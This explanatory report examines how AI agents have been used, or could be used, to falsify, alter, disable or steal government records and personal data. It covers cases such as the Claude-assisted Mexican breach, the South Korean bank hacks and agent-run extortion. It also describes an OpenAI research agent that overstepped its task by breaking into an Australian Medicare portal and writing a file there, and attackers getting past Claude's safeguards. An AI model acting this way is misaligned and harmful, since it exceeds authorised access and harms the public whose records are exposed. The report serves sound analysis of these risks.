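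The first protection is the official who decides whether to make the entry. In Slovakia, a forged contract has to convince an officer who reads contracts all day and must have a master's-level degree in law or in surveying and mapping. But these officers are short of time. The Supreme Audit Office of the Slovak Republic found in *Land registry deposits delayed* (2025) that offices missed the legal deadline in 30% of ownership proceedings in 2022, more than 116,000 cases. Unfilled posts for these officers and for registrars rose from eight in 2021 to 47 in 2023. Large numbers of plausible applications written by AI would add to the officers' backlog.

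Most modern registers also keep an audit log of which account changed which entry and when. With a good log, investigators can find and reverse everything a stolen account did. But the log doesn't show who was using the account, so suspicion first falls on the official whose password the thief used.

Backups protect against deletion much better than against falsification. A false entry that nobody notices goes into the next backup too, and after enough months every copy the office still holds may contain it. Paper originals don't have this problem, because a hacker can't edit them. The Slovak auditors were right that making staff print electronic applications and then process them in 12 outdated, unconnected systems was wasteful and made errors and attacks more likely, but it also produced paper copies of the applications.

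Courts are the last resort. Kinstellar notes that a Slovak owner can sue to recover property no matter how much time has passed, while correcting small errors such as typos requires only an application to the register.

### False entries

In January 2023 a Kentucky man, Jesse Kipf, used a doctor's username and password to enter Hawaii's death registry, where he registered his own death and certified it, posing as the doctor. Many government databases then listed him as dead, according to *Pulaski County Man Sentenced for Cyber Intrusion and Aggravated Identity Theft* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Kentucky). He owed more than $116,000 in child support, according to *Man who hacked Hawaii state registry to forge his own death certificate* (The Record). He had also broken into other states' death registries and tried to sell the access.

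A judge sentenced Kipf to 81 months in prison in August 2024. Prosecutors put his unpaid child support and the damage to government and company computers at $195,758.65 in total, with less than $80,000 of that for the computers. They didn't say how officials corrected his death record, but it probably took more work than deleting one line, because other databases had already picked up the false death and somebody had to find and fix each one.

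A Turkish gang ran a business doing the same kind of thing, using false identity papers to get electronic signatures in the names of senior officials. Under Turkish law, these signatures have the same force as handwritten ones, according to Turkish Minute's *Turkish court convicts 257 in e-signature fraud case that exposed state systems*. Police identified 57 false university diplomas, 108 driving licences and four high school diplomas.

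Turkish Minute found that the government's own platforms had produced these documents, so they were not forgeries in the usual sense. Customers could see their new degrees, in subjects including law and pharmacy, in their personal government accounts. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye arrests 197 in fake diploma, driver’s license scandal* (2025) reports that some of the driving licences went to people who could not read. The indictments don't show anyone using the false documents in official business, but an unqualified driver can do harm without using a licence that way.

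The investigation started in 2024 after an official complained that somebody had copied his signature, according to Daily Sabah. In its *Public Announcement Regarding Fake E-Signature Cases*, Turkey's telecommunications regulator, BTK, attributes the investigation to a university's complaint and its own technical checks. BTK cancelled 35 false signatures and later nine more. It also texted everyone who held an electronic signature, explaining how to look up signatures issued in their name. Officials found one false signature, in the name of the head of the state property directorate, before the gang used it. A court convicted 257 of the 286 defendants and sentenced the leader to more than 116 years.

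An agent would have had trouble with the first part of the Turkish scheme, because people had to get the signatures at the offices of the companies that issue them. One of the suspects worked at such an office. Kipf's crime had no in-person step. Once he had the doctor's login, he only had to fill in a web form, which agents do well.

Benefit fraud is also mostly form-filling, and it costs far more. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2023 that fraud accounted for $100 billion to $135 billion of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total. States were under pressure to pay millions of people quickly, and one emergency programme at first let applicants vouch for their own eligibility. Many claims used stolen identities. States have recovered only a small part of the money.

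Here an agent's ability to do repetitive work cheaply would be more useful than any skill at breaking in, since each claim is small. But criminals stole these sums before capable agents existed, so weak checks contributed more to the thefts than the supply of labour did. Agents would add most to the harm where a benefits office has good checks on each claim but too few staff to apply them to a large number of claims.

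Property fraud depends even more on local rules. In many American counties, the recorder's office files any deed in the proper form without deciding whether it is genuine. A forged deed doesn't legally transfer ownership, but the owner may have to go to court to clear the title. The FBI counted $1.3 billion in reported losses to real estate fraud from 2019 to 2023. That total includes other crimes, such as rental scams, and nobody has a good national figure for forged deeds. Many counties now offer owners a free alert when somebody files a document against their property.

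### Altered records

Clerks and other insiders are well placed to alter existing entries because they know which file matters and what a normal change looks like. In June 2026 a Turkish court convicted an Ankara courthouse clerk who had used prosecutors' passwords to close case files in the justice system's database, and sentenced him to decades in prison. The files concerned the Gülen movement, which Turkey classes as a terrorist organisation. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Savcıların şifresi ile UYAP'tan FETÖ dosyalarını kapattı* (2026) lists bribery, forgery, tampering with evidence and membership of the organisation among his crimes.

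An altered record is usually easy to correct, but it may be impossible to undo what people did because of it. For example, prosecutors can reopen a file that somebody closed improperly, but the suspect may have left or evidence may have been lost in the months it was closed.

The Turkish diploma gang altered records too. Its members turned failed driving tests into passes and raised the grades of students who wanted to transfer to other universities. Driving schools in several cities cooperated, so even though the gang had officials' signatures, it still relied on people in the institutions whose records it was changing.

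### Unavailable records

On 19 December 2024 a cyberattack shut down state registers run by Ukraine's Ministry of Justice, which manages about 60 databases. Ukrainian investigators suspect hackers from Russian military intelligence. Officials had to record births, marriages and deaths on paper, and property sales, leases and mortgages stopped, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*.

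The hackers claimed to have destroyed all the data, including backup copies in Poland, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack* (2024) reported. This appears to have been false, or at least incomplete. The justice minister said that no data had been lost, in Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*. The ministry brought the registers back in stages:

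- By 30 December notaries could again register wills, inheritance cases and powers of attorney.
- On 4 January the civil registry reopened for births and marriages.
- On 9 January the company register followed.
- On 20 January the ministry announced that the property register and the remaining critical registers were working again.

Even then, staff had to add a month of paper records. Notaries got five working days to enter the work they had done offline. *Ukraine* (2025), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, advised property owners to check their entries and to have missing ones rebuilt from contracts and ownership certificates. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council has made backups of state databases mandatory.

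Slovakia's land registry went offline on 5 January 2025, while Ukraine was still recovering. The attackers demanded €12 million to unlock the data, and the state didn't pay. The Record's *Slovakia’s land registry hit by biggest cyberattack in country’s history, minister says* reports that house purchases and mortgages stalled across the country and that Bratislava could no longer issue parking permits automatically.

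The registry had four backups, and the attackers had compromised only one. An opposition MP who met the registry's head said officials could check the data by comparing the copies, according to *Opposition*, a report by Slovakia's news agency, TASR. The newest copies dated from Friday 3 January, two days before the attack, so little can have been missing. Yet the public could not look up current ownership records until 28 February, almost eight weeks after the attack. The registry's new head said in TASR's *Land-registry Services with Updated Data to Be Restored on Friday* that the office was using replacement systems because backups of the old ones might still contain harmful software.

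Both countries seem to have kept nearly all their data, but both lost weeks of normal business. Even with a backup, officials need clean computers to restore the records to, and somebody has to confirm that the records are accurate before a bank will lend against a house. Recovery time does not depend much on whether a person or an agent carried out the attack. Agents could make such attacks more frequent, though, and a small city's records office is likely to have fewer than four backups.

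### Copied records

Copying records does less damage to a register than changing or destroying them, but it is the hardest harm to undo. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had copied background-check files on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. American officials blamed China. The files held details of relatives, finances and health. The government paid for identity monitoring, but the hackers had also taken 5.6 million people's fingerprints, which can't be replaced.

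The evidence about agents is also strongest for copying. In February 2026 the security company Gambit reported that somebody had used Claude to break into Mexican government bodies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story, puts the stolen data at 150 gigabytes, including tax and voter records, civil registry files and government employees' logins.

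Gambit's fuller report in April counted nine government bodies and dated the campaign from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. According to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands on the victims' machines. Investigators recovered 1,088 instructions from the operator, which led to 5,317 commands, about five per instruction. The operator also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sort data from 305 government servers into 2,597 reports. Accounts differ on whether one person or a small group was responsible, but they agree that the job took fewer people than it normally would.

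Most of the institutions that replied disputed some of this:

- The national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months.
- The tax authority also dismissed the report, according to SC Media.
- The state of Jalisco denied a breach and said that only federal networks had been affected.
- Anthropic said it had investigated, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. It acknowledged that the attacker had eventually got past Claude's safeguards, though Claude went on refusing some requests.
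- OpenAI said it had banned the attacker's accounts and that its tools had refused requests that broke its rules.

Jalisco's denial supports Gambit's account as much as it weakens it, because it implies that somebody did get into federal networks, which the two federal bodies deny. Anthropic's reply is the best evidence that an agent took part, since the company could see the accounts and did not want to publicise the fact. The reply doesn't confirm how much was stolen. OpenAI's statement seems to conflict with Gambit's account of GPT-4.1, but both could be true if the model refused to help with hacking and then summarised data that looked like ordinary office files.

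Both sides had reasons to distort their accounts. Gambit announced its findings on the day it came out of secrecy with $61 million in funding, and a government that admits losing its tax records risks lawsuits and resignations.

The most quoted figure, 195 million, is a count of records, which probably include companies, dead people and duplicates. Some articles call them "identities" or citizens, but Mexico has only about 130 million people. The 150 gigabytes of stolen data comes to less than 800 bytes per record, enough for a name, a tax number and an address but not for a detailed tax file, unless the attacker had compressed the data. He may not have copied all the tax records, since Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* says that he "accessed" them and built a tool for looking them up live.

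The theft of other records would be serious even if that number were much too high. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* quotes Gambit as listing 15.5 million vehicle records, with names and addresses, and 3.6 million property-owner records. SOCRadar also reports the theft of health information and sensitive details about victims of domestic violence.

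Anthropic described two more cases in September 2026 and classed both as espionage. The Russian group that had agents run its phishing campaigns also broke into a government technology authority in North Africa and copied the 300,000 or more identity records, along with company-register entries for over 500,000 businesses. People chose each target, and Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and organised the stolen data.

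The second group were Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, and at least two were undergraduates. They took names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic doesn't say how many people were affected. It doesn't claim that a state directed the group, although one member was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic says the group did hands-on work only against victims inside China. If so, its automated agents may have taken the foreign records with little supervision.

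Anthropic names neither agency, so outsiders can't check its account. Copying official records is therefore graded "access documented". Clear public confirmation from Mexico or either of the other governments would raise it to the top grade for anyone who counts exposure itself as a loss.

### Has an agent changed a record?

The nearest case comes from the Indian payment thefts, in which intruders with AI help tampered with private companies' records and approvals so that the companies' own payment systems sent out money. Nobody has published an equivalent case involving birth records, court files or land titles.

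Agents have come close to changing official records in other ways. Anthropic reports that the Changsha group reached a retailer's live systems and showed that it could modify them. In Mexico, the attacker sought as many government employees' identities as he could get, and Gambit didn't know what, if anything, he had done with them. Kipf and the Ankara clerk each used an official's login. An attacker who holds thousands of such logins has probably finished the hardest part of altering a record, even if he took them only to read files.

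AI has also helped people forge documents without changing official records. A pro-Russian propaganda operation that used Claude produced fake letters from the army and police of the Central African Republic. Such a letter can fool a newspaper reader, but an official who checks the records will find no trace of it. The Turkish diplomas were more dangerous because an official who checked would have found them on record.

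The evidence that agents can alter official records or file false ones is graded "argued only", which probably understates what they can do. Agents have used stolen passwords on real systems and fill in web forms every day, so an agent that already had an official's login would probably succeed in a test on a copy of a register. The evidence that agents can make records unavailable is graded "shown in tests", because an agent that has taken over a whole simulated network could also erase the data on it. Agents destroyed data in the card thefts that Gambit investigated, though it belonged to businesses.

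### Why people fear silent alteration more than they see it

A well-made false entry is harder to detect than a ransom attack or data theft because it looks like the thousands of true entries around it. A ransom attack comes with a demand, and stolen data tends to surface when somebody offers it for sale or leaves a server exposed. The known cases of false entries are only those that were caught, and nobody can say how many others succeeded. The lack of any public case of an agent making false entries is therefore weaker evidence of safety than, for example, the lack of an agent-run attack that shut down a land registry, which the whole country would have noticed.

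People also fear tampering because a few altered records could cast doubt on the whole register. After the attack in Slovakia, the agriculture minister assured the public that nobody could have changed ownership data. Kinstellar still advised owners to check that the restored register listed the right owner, plot, mortgage and rights of way. If officials had found even a few altered titles, every bank and buyer would have had reason to doubt the rest. An attacker may not need to alter anything, because a believable claim of tampering could be enough to send people to the registry with their old contracts.

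Silent alteration probably is rare, however. A false entry earns nothing until someone relies on it, and relying on it exposes it to people who know it is false. A man who sells a stranger's house has to find a buyer, and the buyer will want to move in. Records also have to agree with each other. A house sale leaves a contract, a payment, a tax record and often a mortgage, held by different offices, so changing one creates a mismatch that somebody may notice.

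Agents weaken this second protection more than the first. Making false records match across six databases is tedious, which is one reason people seldom try, and tedium doesn't deter an agent. But an agent can't change what the neighbours remember, and one that makes up data, as Claude did for the spies in 2025, is badly suited to work in which one wrong date can expose the whole scheme.

Most intruders have little reason to falsify official records. Spies want to keep reading them, and an altered entry might reveal the intrusion. Extortionists want the victim to notice, so a discreet change wouldn't serve them. Thieves can usually make more from a false invoice than from a false diploma, which needs a customer who will pay for it and keep quiet. That leaves people with a personal stake in a particular record, such as debtors, defendants or failed students. Few of them could break into a government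 system in the past. A capable agent could enable more of them to do so, and each would want to alter only one line.

The records most at risk are those that nobody looks at for years, such as the title to an empty plot whose owner lives abroad. Comparing a record with its backups will reveal a change only if it was made after the oldest backup. Many American counties notify owners who sign up of every change to their records. This works however the change was made, but it fails if the address on file is out of date or the intruder changed it first.

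## What can an AI agent do with personal data?

In December 2024 Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old student in Massachusetts, used a contractor's login to steal records from PowerSchool, whose software many North American schools use to manage student information. He threatened to publish data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers unless he received about $2.85 million in Bitcoin. The records included home addresses, some medical information and Social Security numbers, which Americans use to open bank accounts and get credit.

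PowerSchool paid a ransom and received a video that appeared to show the data being deleted. Five months later, several school districts received new demands based on the same data. PowerSchool offered the people affected two years of identity protection, but a seven-year-old will probably keep the same Social Security number for life. Toronto's school board found that some of its stolen records went back to 1985. A judge sentenced Lane to four years in prison. There is no public count of students or teachers who lost money from the theft.

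Paying a ransom also achieved little after the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical bills and prescriptions for much of the United States. The thieves took data on about 193 million people. The company's owner, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million, but the gang's leaders kept all of it, and the affiliate who had carried out the attack said he still had the data. A second gang then demanded more money. Patients mostly noticed the shutdown of Change's systems, because pharmacies couldn't check their insurance and some people had to pay full price for medicine or go without. It is much less clear what has happened to their data since.

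Criminals can steal personal data, demand a ransom for it, or use it to profile the people it describes. They have now used agents for all three, though no public account confirms that anyone paid in the cases below. Lane's theft sets a high standard for comparison, because he stole tens of millions of people's records without any reported help from AI.

### Extortion by one person and an agent

In July 2025 a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks*. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

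Claude helped with nearly every step, including the break-ins. The criminal also let it decide which data to copy. Claude then used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote alarming ransom notes that appeared on their screens. Anthropic, which disclosed the case that August, thought such an attack would previously have needed a team. It banned the accounts and built a tool to detect similar activity.

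Working out how much to demand may have been the most valuable part of this. Security Boulevard also describes a criminal who relied on Claude to write ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200 a package, so the software for locking a victim's files is a minor expense. Reading a hospital's accounts to judge what it could afford takes a person time and some financial knowledge, and an extortionist with 17 victims would have to do it for each one.

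An agent can't make a criminal's promise to delete stolen data more believable, though, and victims have become reluctant to pay for that promise. Coveware, a company that negotiates with extortionists, reported that victims paid in only 19% of the pure data theft cases it handled in the third quarter of 2025.

JadePuffer, a ransomware case from July 2026, involved more automation. The security company Sysdig found that a single hacker had used agents to write attack code, steal data and negotiate with the victim, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*. At one point an agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. A Sysdig specialist said that someone with no ransomware skills might be able to run the same kind of operation.

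The details suggest that such a person might run it badly. Aaron Walton, an analyst at another security company, Expel, told Axios that the AI may have made up the Bitcoin address for the ransom. He also said that the attack had not encrypted the victim's data in a way that allowed recovery. If he is right about both, the victim could not have paid the hacker or recovered its files. Professional gangs usually try to restore the files of victims who pay, because future victims would otherwise have no reason to pay. An incompetent agent can therefore do as much damage as a competent one, even if it earns its owner nothing.

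Extortion by agents is graded "access documented". Agents have stolen data from real organisations and helped make the demands, but nobody has publicly confirmed a payment. The data destroyed in the JadePuffer case would count as a loss even without a payment, but the evidence for it comes from one security company's account of an unnamed victim.

### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' customer data and demands money not to publish it. In September 2026, Anthropic described several groups of suspected affiliates who had used Claude in their attacks, but it did not name the victims.

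| Victim | What the attackers reached |
|---|---|
| A technology provider | More than a terabyte of data, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records |
| An airline | Systems holding tens of millions of passenger records |
| A business software provider | Data belonging to about 200 of its corporate customers |
| Another business software provider | Data belonging to thousands of its corporate customers |
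| An energy company | Control of the car chargers in customers' homes, by the attackers' own account |

The thefts from the two software providers show why the number of break-ins is a poor measure of this kind of crime. People whose data was stolen may never have heard of the provider that lost it, and the company they dealt with may have done nothing wrong.

The thefts were fast. One software company lost data in bulk within hours of the first access. In another attack, the intruder went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One affiliate took login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Axios cites research by the security company Sygnia on another criminal, a lone hacker who used AI to finish in 72 hours an attack that would normally have taken weeks.

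Across the cases in its report, Anthropic found that people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and working out how to make money. But they often didn't understand the systems they had broken into. They gave the AI a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left it to work out where the data was. Without the AI, someone who steals from a different company every few days would have to learn a new set of systems each time.

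Anthropic gives no figure for ransoms. The only specific income it mentions is two rewards, of $2,000 and $5,000, that one attacker claimed to have collected for reporting security flaws to companies he had also robbed and extorted. Another affiliate ran a shop for stolen card details and built a searchable service from the data taken in several French thefts. One of those thefts included the bank account numbers of about 400,000 telecoms customers.

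Some of the attackers may have paid very little for the AI. When they found a victim's key for paid AI services, they took that too, and they used one such key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim was presumably charged for that use.

### The South Korean banks

The attacks on South Korean banks came to light on 30 September 2026. By 6 October, they had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). The same day, President Lee Jae Myung said only that "signs have emerged" of agents in at least some of the attacks, a weaker claim than many headlines made.

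Better evidence came a day later from CrowdStrike, an American security company. It found servers on which the attacker had left his own files exposed, including records of his AI sessions. He had used ARTEX, a Chinese-made agent for testing computer security, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

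Many reports also mention "Claude agents", which may be misleading. The attacker used Claude Code, but that program can run on other companies' models, and CrowdStrike's report names GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 as models he used with it. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) points out that it is unclear which model powered his other sessions.

Two lenders account for almost all the people affected. Yegaram Savings Bank reported about 40,000, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000, whose names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits were exposed. KB Kookmin and Hana, two of the country's largest banks, reported 119 and 89 people respectively. The attacker got into some very large institutions but took little data from most of them. At the banks whose details are public,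 he reached side systems, such as a service that lets loan brokers check on applications.

The police know much less about who did it. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that by 8 October they had identified 28 internet addresses, most of which only hid the attacker's real location, and could not say whether the attacker was one person or a group. The best clue was a CV that the attacker had asked the AI to write for a 26-year-old security researcher from Guangdong in southern China, but the attacker had first entered a birth date that implied an age of 19. The police may never find the attacker. Of 18 suspected overseas attacks on Korean financial companies since 2024, 16 remain unsolved, according to a lawmaker's figures in The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026).

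His plan for the data is also uncertain. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that he wanted money, partly because he had asked the AI where people sell stolen Korean data. But according to Bot Mutiny, the news site BleepingComputer reported that the records contained no specific plan for making any. He may have stolen the data first and looked for buyers afterwards, which would fit both accounts. No sale is publicly known. Korea's financial regulator still warned customers on 6 October to expect phishing and loan scams. The warning was justified because a caller who knows someone's income and loan limit can easily pass for the bank.

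This case is the strongest public evidence of data theft by agents, because the banks admitted losing the data and CrowdStrike recovered the attacker's files. If exposure counts as a loss, mass theft of personal data by agents is therefore "harm documented". The scale was about a thousandth of that of the PowerSchool theft. AI was only part of the explanation. The head of the regulator admitted that the official response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

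ARTEX's developer responded by withdrawing the public versions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The withdrawal does not affect copies people had already downloaded.

Later in October, Seoul police announced a separate case. They accuse seven people of stealing 8.2 million pieces of personal information and other records from more than 90 hospitals, private academies and businesses since September 2025. The group allegedly used AI against 60 of these organizations. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the group demanded a total of 360 million won ($272,000) from 38 victims.

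That is an average of about $7,200 each. By comparison, a Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for a single victim's data. If AI makes it cheap to rob a private academy, a $7,200 demand becomes worth making, and a small business might well pay it without calling the police.

The Korean case is weaker evidence that AI turns beginners into hackers. The alleged leader, though self-taught, had worked for a security company, carrying out mock attacks. From what the police have said, the group also robbed about a third of its victims without AI. Investigators could get one of the better available measurements of uplift by comparing how long the break-ins took and how much they earned with and without AI, since the same people did both.

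### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Someone who writes under a false name usually gives away small facts over the years, such as a city, a job, a dog's name or an unusual hobby. Together these facts may identify the writer, but an investigator used to need hours to identify each person, and most people were safe because nobody would put in that time.

That protection has become much weaker, according to Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They gave an agent internet access and asked it to identify users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, from their writing. They also asked it to identify people Anthropic had interviewed about their use of AI, from transcripts Anthropic had published without names. The agent could identify people in both groups, and few of the names it gave were wrong.

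The researchers also tested a more controlled version of the task, in which the system had to match people across two sets of profiles. It noted clues in each person's writing, searched the other set for likely matches and compared the best candidates in detail. Older methods worked on tidy data, such as lists of film ratings, whereas this one could use ordinary text from any site. They tried it on three sets of people:

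- Hacker News users and their profiles on LinkedIn, where people list their jobs under their real names.
- People who discussed films in different communities on the forum site Reddit.
- Reddit users whose posting history the researchers had split into an earlier and a later half, as if two people had written it.

In the best result, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it made were correct. The best older method found almost none of the true matches at that level of accuracy.

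These conditions probably favour the system. To check its answers, the researchers needed Hacker News users who had openly linked their accounts to their real identities. Such people may write more freely about themselves than a whistleblower would. Splitting one person's history in two also gives both halves the same interests and habits. The results are therefore a better guide to the risk for ordinary forum users than for people who take care to stay anonymous.

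A 90% success rate also means that if the system named a thousand people, about a hundred of the names would be wrong. A fraudster could tolerate that error rate, but wrongly naming someone as the author of a racist account or a leak could do more harm than a correct identification would have.

An agent can also learn a lot about people without finding their names. In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich asked language models to infer details such as location, income and sex from Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and using it cost roughly a hundredth as much as having people do the same work.

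Identifying anonymous writers is graded "shown in tests". A real case would be hard to recognise, because the victim would know only that somebody had identified them, not how they did it.

### A search site for political opponents

In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think-tanks, and their software suppliers. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found he had broken into at least 14. From one campaign-management company he took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Elsewhere he took party membership and donor lists, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors.

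He then built a search engine for the data and loaded it with tens of millions of entries, many of which other people had stolen earlier. These included health identity numbers and information from justice-system breaches. The search engine matched names, phone numbers and identity numbers across these collections. He published it on the dark web, where anyone could look up people connected with the political movement he opposed.

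Activists were exposing their opponents long before capable AI. In 2008, somebody published the membership list of the British National Party, a far-right party, and some of the people on it received threats. But that list contained only what the party knew about its members. The activist's site, which one person built, could show someone's politics alongside records from their health care or a court case.

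The site is ordinary software that answers searches without AI. Anthropic could stop the activist from using Claude but could not take back what Claude had already helped him build. Only Anthropic has described the case in detail, and nobody has publicly connected a threat or an attack to the site, so this kind of profiling counts as "access documented".

### Sorting stolen data

Stolen data is usually disorganized. It might be a database with no explanation of its columns, or ten years of somebody's email. Reading all 15,000 messages in the stolen mailbox would have taken the activist 125 hours at half a minute each. If the messages average 500 tokens and a cheap model charges 30 cents per million tokens, the model could read them all for $2.25.

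Using an agent instead of people saves far more money in sorting stolen data than in any other step of these crimes. An agent that breaks into networks often fails, and thieves can already buy working logins cheaply. Language models sort text more reliably than they do anything else, and mistakes matter less because a thief can read a list of 50 promising messages himself. Sorting also can't trigger an alarm, since the data is already on the thief's computer.

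The attacker in Mexico used AI to sort stolen government data, and the Russian espionage group used it to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic argues that AI lowers attackers' costs while leaving the possible payoff from each attack largely unchanged. Using AI to sort stolen data may be an exception, because it can make the data more valuable to the thief. For example, a blackmailer can't use an embarrassing letter in a stolen mailbox until he finds it. Sorting can also add value to data stolen years ago, which better security can no longer protect.

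The main reason for doubt is that much stolen data seems never to be used. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office examined the 24 largest reported breaches from 2000 to mid-2005 and found clear evidence that only four had led to fraud. The study is old, and the true number may have been higher because fraud often can't be traced to a particular breach.

AI will change a great deal if stolen data goes unused because sorting it is too much work, but little if it goes unused because nobody can turn it into money. The second explanation fits card numbers and passwords better. They come in neat lists that ordinary software can sort, and the bank's check at the moment of payment stops the thief.

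In 2020, a blackmailer who had the therapy notes of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, emailed patients directly and demanded €200 in Bitcoin from each. He didn't need AI because the records were already sorted by patient. Almost nobody paid, even though therapy notes are some of the most sensitive information a person can have. A Finnish court later convicted a man of nearly 21,000 attempts at blackmail but only 20 completed ones.

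Paying would have gained the patients very little, because the blackmailer had already published some of the notes and had briefly put the whole database online by mistake. He also sent everyone much the same message. A blackmailer with an AI agent could pick out the patients with the most to lose, and some of them might pay. Even so, the case suggests that blackmailing ordinary people one at a time brings in little money, and that AI would have to improve on a very low success rate.

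Despite the low success rate, thousands of patients had their notes published, and many described lasting fear and shame. A thief who wants money may give up when nobody pays, but an activist, a stalker or a hostile government doesn't need to make money from the data. Their main obstacle was the time it took to find one person among millions of records, and AI has reduced that obstacle more than any other.

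Organisations can limit the data an intruder could find by deleting records they no longer need. Toronto's schools would have had far less data to lose in 2024 if the system had not still held the details of pupils from 1985.

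## Can an agent do such harm when no criminal directs it?

An agent can break into a computer system without any criminal telling it to. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending got into an Australian government website and read non-public files. Other agents have deleted a company's live data or followed an outsider's orders. The confirmed losses are tiny compared with those from human crime, and there is no public case of an agent stealing for itself. But criminal law mostly depends on somebody having meant to do wrong, so it is hard to apply to these cases.

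### The Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, has a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Coker (2026) describes the site's information as non-sensitive.

OpenAI's research team had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. It then got into the Medicare portal between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The article draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Some reports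 give the date as 18 June, which was still the date in America.

OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file, which it then read back. The test file did no damage, but it showed that the agent could write to a government server as well as read from it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted any data, or kept a way back in.

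Some press coverage blurs this. The headlines of SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) and Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) could easily make readers think of medical histories. Accounts also differ on what the non-public material was. OpenAI mentioned program files and settings in its email, while Pearlman (2026) described non-public Medicare statistics in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Neither description includes anything about a patient.

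"No evidence" is a weaker statement than "it didn't happen", and companies that have lost data often use the phrase before they know the facts. The phrase deserves more trust here because a developer can normally keep a record of every command its agent runs. After his own agencies had investigated, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in November that there was a "clear indication" that the agent had obtained no personal details.

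The agent reached three systems besides the Medicare portal, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed Australian government "websites" without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

OpenAI's staff gave the agent its goal, but it kept pursuing that goal by means nobody had approved. That makes it an overstepping agent, although the Australian government's term, "a rogue AI agent", suggests it had plans of its own. A human researcher who couldn't get figures from one institute would normally write and ask for them, or make do with what was public. OpenAI has called the behaviour "misaligned", meaning that it departed from what the developer wanted. A likely cause is that companies train agents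 by rewarding them for completing tasks over a huge number of practice runs. If the scoring ignores how the agent got the answer, the agent learns to keep trying.

### How long it took to come out

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
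| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Apparently nobody knew for more than half of this time. OpenAI found the incident only because it was reviewing billions of past runs after its test agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI then took 29 days to tell the agency, and the Australian government took 14 more to tell the public.

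OpenAI emailed its warning at 2:42 a.m. to an address the public uses to report security problems. Guardian Australia reported in October that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email. Staff at Services Australia found it the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox and spent the following days confirming that the weakness was real. They treated it much like a tip from a hobbyist, which was reasonable given where it was sent.

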